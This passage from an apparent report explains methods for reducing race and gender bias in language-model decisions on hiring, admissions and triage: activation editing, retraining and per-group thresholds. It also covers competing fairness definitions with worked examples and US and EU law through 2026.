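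Agreement with the nurses, measured by kappa, fell in all five models after blinding, by between 0.014 for Gemini and 0.228 for Nemotron. Young and Matthews note that the loss of age may explain part of this. They ran a follow-up with age left in, but report only its flip rates and directional ratios, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to age. Even a higher kappa with age included would be hard to interpret, because the nurses knew each patient's age and may have given it too much or too little weight. A better test would run the models on the same notes with and without age, and compare how many patients whose scans later showed bleeding they miss in each case.

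## Editing, retraining and output adjustment

Instructions and blinding change only the text given to a model. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also change the calculations that turn the text into an answer. Any organization that receives scores from a model can change how it uses them to make decisions.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait such as gender often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space. *Concept editing* moves every point to the same position along that direction while the model runs, which makes it harder for later calculations to use the trait.

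Karvonen and Marks, whose realistic hiring prompts defeated anti-bias instructions, tried this on four open-weight models. To find the directions, they used the short, invented decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' audit. For each trait and each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Average the activations from questions about each of two groups, such as Black and White people. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
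2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely don't dominate. Scale the list to a length of 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Find the position of each average along *u*, written *r*·*u*, and take the midpoint: *b* = (*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*)/2.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

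Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer and for every token, for race and gender together.

Suppose the two group averages lie at 3 and −1 along *u*, so their midpoint *b* is 1. The edit moves an activation at 2.6 to 1 by subtracting 1.6*u*, and moves one at −0.4 to 1 by adding 1.4*u*. It doesn't change the part of an activation at right angles to *u*.

A simpler edit sets every value to 0. This would also put both groups in the same place, but in this example 0 is much closer to one group's average than to the other's. Zeroing can also move a model far from its usual values. In early trials, it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

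The midpoint edit reduced racial gaps, which had reached 12 percentage points in realistic prompts, to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. It also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges, although the directions it used came from prompts that signalled race in other ways.

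Scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These scores don't measure whether the hiring decisions got better, and the résumés came with no record of who would have done the job well. Testing that would require applicants of known quality, like those in Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment.

The edit doesn't remove all information about a person's group, because dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 tilts *u* away from the line between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the averages differed by (4, 4), and the standard deviations were 1 and 2. The scaled difference is (4, 2), and after the edit the averages still differ by (−0.8, 1.6). They are 1.8 apart instead of 5.7, so a program could still tell the groups apart to some extent. Karvonen and Marks wanted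 to stop race and gender from influencing decisions and did not try to remove every trace of them.

Editing requires access to the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not edit these models. An employer that uses such a model depends on the provider to edit it. Karvonen and Marks also tested only Black and White applicants, and only men and women.

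### Edits that fail in a new prompt

Earlier work had found that edits transfer poorly. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models assess invented applicants to universities and jobs, whose names each suggested one of four racial groups. They looked for a *subspace*, a set of many directions, rather than a single direction. They took pairs of applicants, replaced the part of one applicant's activations that lay in the subspace with the other's, and compared the resulting decision with the one the model made when they swapped the names instead. They adjusted the subspace to make the two decisions agree as often as possible. For Gemma 2B, the best subspace for admissions had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the decisions agreed 85% of the time.

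To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average across all races. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across the four races for the same qualifications, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. The table shows the results of using subspaces learned from Gemma's admissions decisions.

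| Where they applied the edit | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile written as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The edit carried over to hiring but not to a new layout. When the profile was a bulleted list, the bias score fell by two-thirds only because the model's acceptance rate dropped from about 41% to 4%. When Nguyen and Tan deleted a subspace learned from hiring decisions instead of averaging it, Gemma rejected every job applicant and so got a perfect bias score of 0. Tests of an edit should therefore report each group's acceptance rate alongside the gap. When race was stated, averaging all of the layer's activations, including those unrelated to race, worked about as well as averaging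 only the subspace. On Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately took their directions from invented questions before testing them on real résumés. Their edit transferred better, but it isn't clear why. Their models were several times larger, they changed one direction per trait instead of 500, and they edited every layer instead of one. Neither study varied these factors separately. An employer should test an edit on its own prompt, and again whenever the prompt changes.

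A person's group may also affect a decision through other concepts, such as expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent* (2026) identified a direction for expertise and found that pushing activations along it changed hiring decisions. Internal signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups even when the models' behaviour didn't directly show a difference. If a model has already lowered its estimate of an applicant's expertise because of race, removing race at a later layer won't correct that estimate. Editing every layer should reduce this risk.

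### Edits with adjustable strength

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, developed an edit that the user can make stronger or weaker while the model is in use. It replaces an activation *h* with

> *h* + *λ*(*a* × *h* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers as long as *h*, and the multiplication goes number by number. At *λ* = 0 the model is unchanged, and at *λ* = 1 the edit has its full strength. (This *b* is not the midpoint in Karvonen and Marks's method.)

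The researchers set *a* and *b* by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The model lost a point when its answer matched the gender stereotype it favoured for an occupation at that point in training, and gained one otherwise. This pushed it towards giving both answers equally often. The researchers also penalised the size of the numbers in *a* and *b* so that the edit would change fewer activations, and limited how far the edited model's answers could move from the original's.

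In the test, language models read sentences about two workers and chose which one a pronoun referred to. Bias was measured on sentences with no clear answer, as the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers for each occupation. These gaps were averaged by size, ignoring direction. Accuracy was measured on sentences with a clear answer. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

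| Model | *λ* | Bias | Accuracy | "Don't know" | Clear questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 60.4% | 88.5% | 13.6% | 76% |
| | 0.6 | 21.5% | 99.9% | 30.2% | 70% |
| | 1 | 5.9% | 99.7% | 45.6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 53.5% | 97.8% | 10.9% | 87% |
| | 0.4 | 34.1% | 99.8% | 10.3% | 90% |
| | 1 | 6.6% | 99.9% | 17.9% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 58.5% | 99.7% | 26.2% | 74% |
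| | 1 | 26.9% | 99.9% | 26.5% | 73% |

The share of all questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly fell from about 76% to 54%. Its reported accuracy rose by 11 points to 99.7%, but that figure must leave out the questions it declined to answer, because it said "don't know" to 45.6% of them. A screening model that behaved this way would send many clear cases to human reviewers. That may be acceptable, but it takes staff time and brings back whatever biases the reviewers have.

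The losses were much smaller for the other two models. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 5 points at full strength for a similar reduction in bias, and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing but kept nearly half of its bias. These results come from pronoun questions, and the other tests used images of people, so the size of the trade-off for résumés is unknown. The reward is also based on the assumption that both answers are equally good, which suits two equally qualified applicants but not a pool in which some are better than others.

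*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports accuracy for text profiles from online forums. On data from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, removing information associated with users' display names cut the gap in true positive rates from 4.5 to 1.5 points and lowered the score on the main task from 69.7 to 68.0. Removing random information barely changed the gap. Attempts to remove gender information were less successful, and the gap grew slightly on three of four forums. On two of those three, removing random information had about the same effect, so the growth may be noise.

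### Retraining the model

Editing has to happen every time the model runs, while retraining changes the model permanently. In a common retraining method, a developer copies each training case, changes the person's apparent group in the copy, gives both versions the same answer and trains the model on these swapped pairs. The swapped details then don't help the model predict the answer. Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) note in *FairLMs* that this method requires only the training texts and a list of words to change.

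Like the paired test, swapping can miss clues to a person's group that remain in the text. If past managers undervalued Black applicants, and a developer changes Lakisha Robinson's name on her résumé but leaves Howard University, a historically Black university, both copies carry the low rating and the model can learn to penalise Howard. In medicine, the same answer may also be wrong for one of the copies, because sudden pain low in the abdomen can have different causes in a woman and a man.

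Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, retrained four medical and general models without needing recorded answers. They used *preference optimization*, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. They started with about 1,500 clinical questions that did not mention the patient's demographics, and a stronger model, Gemini, answered each one. They then added a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question and had the model they were training answer it twice. The answer closer in meaning to Gemini's became the preferred one. For each pair, training reduces

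> loss = −ln *σ*(*β* × (*A* − *B*) − *γ*)

where *A* and *B* are the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *β* controls how strongly the difference counts, and *γ* is the lead the preferred answer should have.

This works even if neither answer is biased. Over many questions, the model learns to answer as if the demographic details weren't there. Before training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions, and by 35 points on one. Training reduced the average of the largest gaps in all four models. In a triage task, where the models rated how much they agreed with statements about patients, the remaining differences between groups were small enough to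 be due to chance. Results were nearly as good when each model acted as its own teacher.

Poulain and colleagues found "no major decrease" in accuracy on 500 biomedical questions. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test could have missed a drop as large as the 3.7 points that Gemma-3 12B lost when it was edited. The test also didn't measure whether treatment or triage decisions were correct, which matters most where a patient's sex affects the risk.

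### Reducing one bias and increasing another

A remedy for gender bias could change how a model treats race or religion, because models learn these concepts from texts in which they occur together. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested for this in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each of four techniques at race, gender, religion and profession bias in turn, and measured all four biases every time. Two techniques removed a direction from the activations, one changed the model's weights, and one was an instruction in the prompt.

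The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares how likely the model finds a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. If *L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and *S* the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the overall score is

> *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50

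The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. The scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5%.

Some drops in the overall score occur because the model has become less coherent, so the second figure doesn't mean that other biases grew in 31.5% of cases. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a remedy lowers *S* to 55 and *L* to 80, the score is still 72, although the model is less stereotyped. However, Chand and colleagues also found many cases in which the stereotype score itself rose for a bias that the remedy had not targeted.

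Most of these remedies also failed to reduce the targeted stereotype score reliably. A technique with no effect would reduce it about half the time by chance. Two of the techniques and the prompt instruction reduced it in 35% to 45% of runs. Only the change to the weights reduced it more than half the time, in 72.5% of runs, and Chand and colleagues had trained it on sentences from the same benchmark. The religion test has 78 sentences, so its margin of error is about 11 points, and some of the apparent spillover onto religion may be noise.

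The study is a good reason to check for spillover, but it provides little evidence of how often an effective remedy causes it in real decisions. Karvonen and Marks measured bias only by race and gender, the two traits they edited, so their edit could have changed how the models treated older or disabled applicants without anyone noticing.

### A different threshold for each group

An organization can adjust a model's decisions without changing the model. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a well-known method that sets a separate threshold for each group. In an invented example, a model scores the urgency of 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and each group includes 100 emergencies.

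| Score | Group A: emergencies | Group A: other patients | Group B: emergencies | Group B: other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 80 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 to just under 7 | 8 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

If everyone needs a score of 7 for an urgent bed, the hospital catches 80% of the emergencies in group A but only 60% in group B. Lowering the threshold to 6 for group B alone raises its true positive rate to 80%. Hardt and colleagues call equal true positive rates *equal opportunity*. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are now 10% in group A and 12.2% in group B. The hospital could match them by giving urgent beds to 20 more minor cases in group A, but that would be levelling down, because it would make decisions less accurate for group A without improving them for group B.

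The lower threshold for group B partly corrects for the model underrating that group. As the second row of the table shows, 25% of group B patients who score between 6 and 7 are emergencies, compared with 12% in group A. If the share were 12% in both groups, the lower threshold would give beds to patients in group B while equally sick patients in group A waited. A hospital can't tell which situation it is in from equal true positive rates, so it should check calibration before changing a threshold.

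The change catches 20 more emergencies and uses 80 more urgent beds. A full department would have to take those beds from other patients. If it freed them by raising the threshold for group A, it would miss some of that group's emergencies.

As Zhang and colleagues note, setting the thresholds requires scores, true outcomes and each person's group. Employers often lack the last two, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed and many applicants don't state their race. If an employer uses past hiring decisions in place of true outcomes, the thresholds will equalize agreement with those decisions across groups, including any biases in them. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", the employer can get a score only by seeing the model's probabilities or running each case many times.

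Separate thresholds can also be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests, or to adjust the scores themselves, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding a point to every score in one group would therefore not avoid the problem. An employer can't safely assume that a model's score for a résumé falls outside the ban.

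### How conventional methods compare

Researchers developed most methods for reducing bias before language models existed, for programs that learn from tables. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these methods with eight that rely on a language model, using three well-known datasets on income, reoffending and credit-card default. The table shows results for some of the conventional methods on two of the datasets. The gaps are between men and women, in percentage points, and each figure is an average over four types of conventional model.

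| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: selection-rate gap | Income: true-positive gap | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: selection-rate gap | Reoffending: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Adjust the training data to weaken links with sex | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Train on original and swapped records, then combine | 84.7% | 13.0 | 4.3 | 64.8% | 14.5 | 9.0 |
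| Penalise the model if its output reveals sex | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Change outputs to equalize error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Adjusting the outputs lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when predicting income and 3.7 points when predicting reoffending. Adjusting the training data achieved most of the same reduction in the true-positive gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy lost for a given gain in fairness therefore depends on the method. Whether a method reduces bias also depends on the measure used. Penalising the income model for revealing sex cut the selection-rate gap by nearly three-quarters but more than doubled the true-positive gap.

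For the language-model methods, the researchers turned each row of a table into a sentence and gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples, chosen or altered in various ways to reduce bias. On average across six tests, the conventional methods were 11% more accurate in relative terms, and their gaps between groups were about half as large. Accuracy differed most in lending, where the language-model methods averaged about 67% and the conventional ones 81%. About 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so predicting that nobody would default is more accurate than the language-model average. Using four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the income data.

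Earlier studies reported better results for language models, partly because they used artificially balanced test data, with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to realistic data, the average selection-rate gap more than doubled.

Fine-tuning language models on all the training data, instead of showing them 16 examples, made them competitive with conventional methods. The fine-tuned models were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. Combining fine-tuning with adjusted training data sometimes made predictions much worse. One such combination reduced GPT-4o-mini's selection-rate gap on income from 16.8 percentage points to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%. The drop in accuracy understates the problem because only about a quarter of the people in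 the data have high incomes. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that the share of these high earners the model correctly identified fell from roughly 64% to 15%. If those predictions decided who got a loan, the lender would have narrowed the gap mainly by turning away qualified people in both groups.

These results apply to data already in columns, such as age, occupation and past payments. Li and colleagues did not test free text, which conventional programs can't use until something turns it into numbers. If a language model extracts job-relevant facts from a résumé and a conventional program makes the prediction, as with the admissions rubric, the findings are relevant to the prediction step. They are less informative about ordinary embeddings, where signs of a person's group are hard to separate from other information, as the attempt at orthogonalization in the admissions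 experiment showed.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring and concluded that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. Such a comparison can show that one model is fairer and more accurate than another, but not that an employer could make its current model fairer without losing accuracy.

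## Choosing what fairness should mean for a given decision

When groups differ in their base rates, an imperfect model can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so whoever builds or buys the model has to choose a target. People usually defend one of four targets: treating like cases alike, giving groups equal outcomes, giving groups equal error rates, or doing the least total harm.

A hypothetical emergency department shows how much the choice can matter. It has 2,000 patients and can see 500 of them urgently. A model sorts the patients into two levels of risk, and its estimates are correct for both groups.

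| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 60% chance of being an emergency | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with a 10% chance | 600 | 900 |
| Total emergencies | 300 | 150 |

If the department goes by risk alone, it sees 400 patients from group A and 100 from group B. It catches 240 of group A's emergencies (80%) and 60 of group B's (40%). If it instead sees the 250 highest-risk patients from each group, it catches half of the emergencies in each, 150 in A and 75 in B. In this example, that change equalizes both the selection rates and the true positive rates, but the department catches 90 fewer emergencies in group A and only 15 more in group B.

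### Four targets and their premises

The principle of treating like cases alike assumes that race and sex are not reasons to give or refuse anyone a job, so two applicants who differ in nothing else should get the same answer. A paired test can check this without any record of outcomes. But the principle doesn't determine which cases are alike. If employers passed over Lakisha Robinson earlier in her career, she may have needed more ability than Emily Walsh to build the same résumé. An organization can also apply the same bad criterion to everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that ignores income and credit history and judges applicants by neighbourhood. Its risk scores can be calibrated for every racial group and still shut out creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

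The argument for equal outcomes assumes that groups don't differ in the quality that matters, or differ only because of injustices that the decision shouldn't extend. If so, a gap in interview rates is evidence that something has gone wrong. Equal outcomes may also have wider benefits. Corbett-Davies and Goel mostly oppose fixed group requirements, but they accept that separate lending standards might improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and that a diverse student body may benefit all students. The argument's weak point is its starting assumption, which is plausible for talent but often false for illness. In the invented department, equal shares of urgent places leave 75 more emergencies waiting. An employer could also equalize interview rates by choosing men carefully and women at random, which would do little for the best-qualified women.

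The argument for equal error rates, which applies even when the groups differ, is that everyone with a real emergency has the same claim to urgent care, so the chance of being missed shouldn't depend on a person's group. The main objection is a statistical problem called *infra-marginality*. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of a threshold, including people far from it, so it varies with the mix of cases even when the threshold is the same for all. When the department prioritized patients by risk, it treated patients with the same risk identically, yet it missed 20% of the emergencies in group A and 60% in group B. Equalizing those rates left 150 group A patients with a 60% risk waiting, while 150 group B patients with a 10% risk were seen urgently.

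Defenders can answer by asking why group B's emergencies were harder to recognize. Perhaps nurses write shorter notes when they work through an interpreter. A risk estimate of 10% can be correct even when the hospital knows too little about the patient, so the problem would show up in the gap in error rates but not in a calibration check. In that case, the hospital could fix the problem by improving the notes.

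The last target is to minimise total harm, with each kind of error weighted by the harm it does. If a given error does the same harm whoever suffers it, the best policy is to apply a single risk threshold to everyone. Course notes from the University of Toronto present this as a theorem and add that people dispute whether to accept the framework behind it. The result depends on whose harms are counted, and an employer that sets the weights itself will probably favour its own interests. A total also ignores who suffers, so thirty missed emergencies count the same whether they occur across a city or all in one neighbourhood. *Prioritarians*, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would give extra weight to errors that harm the disadvantaged group. Minimising harm also requires a model that predicts the right outcome. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied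 predicted health-care costs accurately but still overlooked sick Black patients.

### The case against fixed constraints

In a much longer version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that developers shouldn't impose mathematical definitions of fairness as fixed requirements. They prove that enforcing any of several popular definitions almost always leads to a *strongly Pareto dominated* policy, which means that everyone who shares certain broad goals would prefer some other available policy, however they weigh those goals. For example, if a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class enforces one of these definitions, it will almost always admit a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have admitted.

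Equalized odds can leave a college with fewer graduates and fewer minority students than it could otherwise have. It requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups, but setting a separate threshold for each group can rarely match more than one of them. To match both, the college has to choose less accurately within one group. Suppose it admits ten applicants with a 60% chance of graduating and rejects ten from the same group with an 80% chance. Swapping them adds two graduates on average and doesn't change the mix of groups. If the college then gives one majority-group place to a minority applicant, it loses at most one graduate, so it can still expect more graduates as well as more minority students.

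The same reasoning doesn't rule out equal selection rates, because a college can meet that requirement by taking the best applicants from each group. But another prominent definition has a much worse problem than equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a college could satisfy it only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

Defenders of constraints can reply that the better policy in the proof requires a college that wants diversity, predicts accurately and weighs its goals honestly, and that such a college may not exist. People propose constraints for institutions they have reason to distrust. An outsider can check selection rates from records but can't check what an admissions committee was trying to achieve. The better policy may also be illegal if it sets different standards by race. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note,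 the Supreme Court barred American colleges in 2023 from explicitly considering race in admissions.

This is a good argument for publishing group figures and making institutions explain the gaps. It is a weaker argument for requiring equality in triage, because hospitals can often find out who was ill and the requirement can leave high-risk patients waiting. It is stronger in hiring, because employers' estimates of harm rest on incomplete and possibly biased records, while anyone with the records can count interviews.

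### A screener that favours a disadvantaged group

Most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit either slightly favoured Black and female names or showed no gap. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might see a slight preference for Black and female names as a useful correction, because human employers still tend to have the opposite preference.

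That view can look attractive. Llama-3.1-8B accepted roughly 43.5% of applicants with Black names and 40.5% of those with White names. If recruiters then contacted every accepted applicant with a White name but only 92% of those with Black names, matching the ratio that Kline and colleagues measured, about 40% of all applicants with Black names and 40.5% of those with White names would hear from a recruiter, so the two biases would almost cancel out.

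Yet the match is accidental. Other models have smaller leans or none, and the lean can change with the prompt or the next software update. The lean is also the same for all employers, although some discriminate far more than others, and it would create a new gap at a company whose recruiters treat everyone alike. It may do nothing for Black applicants whose names aren't distinctive. Even people who support deliberate corrections have reason to call this one a defect, since nobody decided whom it should help or by how much. But an employer that removes the lean without checking its recruiters could leave Black applicants worse off than before, so it should measure bias in both the model's and the recruiters' decisions.

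### A trait that predicts illness

Treating like cases alike and minimizing harm usually lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when a person's group helps predict the outcome. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss diabetes screening based on age, body mass index and race. They cite Aggarwal and colleagues, who argue that including race, though controversial, makes risk estimates more precise and more equitable.

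Suppose a blood test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of a disease is above 2.5%. Among people of the same age and weight, the risk is 3% in one group and 1% in another of equal size. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone a risk of 2% and recommends no tests, so 300 cases go undetected for every 10,000 people in the higher-risk group. A model that uses group membership recommends testing all 10,000. Nobody in the other group loses anything, because there are enough tests for everyone, which makes this case easier than admissions, where applicants compete for places.

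For years, a widely used medical equation raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%. This adjustment also had statistical support, but it made patients look healthier and could delay their placement on a transplant list. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended an equation without race and wider use of a second blood marker that reduces the need for a racial adjustment.

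A hospital should therefore ask what a group trait stands for and whether it can measure that directly. Race is often a rough substitute for unmeasured causes. Age and sex are harder to replace, and a triage model that ignored them would get a perfect paired-test result but put some patients at risk. Similarly, in criminal justice, women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime later, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for women and men.

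### Equality that helps nobody

Suppose a model catches 90% of the 300 emergencies in group A and 80% of the 150 in group B. A developer could equalize the rates by lowering group A's to 80%. The hospital would then miss 30 more emergencies in group A and just as many as before in group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods encourage this kind of levelling down. Most methods try to shrink a gap while preserving as much overall accuracy as possible, and making results worse for the better-served group shrinks the gap just as well as improving them for the worse-served group. Besides the direct harm, they object that levelling down can stigmatize people and weaken solidarity between groups, and wastes a chance to help the people whose treatment prompted the concern.

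They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equality. With a floor of 90%, the hospital would have to catch 15 more emergencies in group B and could leave group A's care unchanged. Reaching the floor may still take more beds or better information, and someone has to decide how high it should be.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to levelling down, where a better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing from that loss. Under equal shares, the department with 500 urgent places detected 90 fewer emergencies in group A and 15 more in group B. That is a poor exchange, but it isn't levelling down because group B gains. Levelling down is less common when an employer has a fixed number of interviews to give, since any interview one person loses goes to someone else. It can occur when the number isn't fixed, as when the retrained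 GPT-4o-mini narrowed its income gap largely by recognizing far fewer high earners of both sexes.

The one serious argument for accepting such a loss is that it puts pressure on the developer to fix the tool. A hospital might, for example, give up some benefit now by refusing to use a tool for anyone until it works for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether levelling down could promote social change, and conclude that developers can rarely justify it and don't currently collect the evidence they would need to do so.

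### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law includes versions of two of the four targets. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, so the ban on it resembles the requirement to treat like cases alike. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The rule against it starts from unequal outcomes but doesn't forbid all of them.

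The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful.

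A remedy for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination against the successful candidates, and that an employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Conversely, removing names from résumés prevents one form of disparate treatment but may leave a disparate impact unchanged.

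It is usually safer to change a criterion for everyone, for example by dropping an irrelevant diploma requirement or scoring résumés on a job-related rubric. This can change how often each group succeeds without anyone's race affecting how the employer judges their application.

### The law at the end of 2026

The federal government now opposes disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order on April 23, 2025, directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement. Neither the order nor the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 prevents private lawsuits.

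The most important of these is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 over software that many employers use to screen applicants. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age. Workday had pointed out that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, according to HR Dive. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

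Her order of June 22, 2026, allowed several other claims to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are. The order also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses things such as medical leave as proxies for disability. It neither found that Workday had discriminated nor approved a class action on race or sex.

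More than 15,000 people have joined a group age discrimination claim against Workday. The court provisionally approved the group in May 2025, and on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up and to refuse the wider class actions. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer configures the tools differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on the group claim is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

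New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish impact ratios, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025.

Colorado has moved away from regulating outcomes. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* reports the government's argument that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to use race and sex explicitly. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* adds the argument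 that, in hiring and admissions, favouring one group necessarily disadvantages another. This objection is strong against adjusting scores by race but weaker against removing a criterion unrelated to the job.

A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law on April 27, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on May 14 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organizations must give notice when an automated tool influences a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, education or health care. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, though people can still sue under existing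 discrimination law.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires human reviewers to have the training and authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which people largely followed biased advice, suggests that the last condition will be hard to meet. Organizations have to offer the review only to the extent "commercially reasonable". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

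The European Union has postponed the main requirements of its AI Act, which classifies systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and emergency patient triage as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

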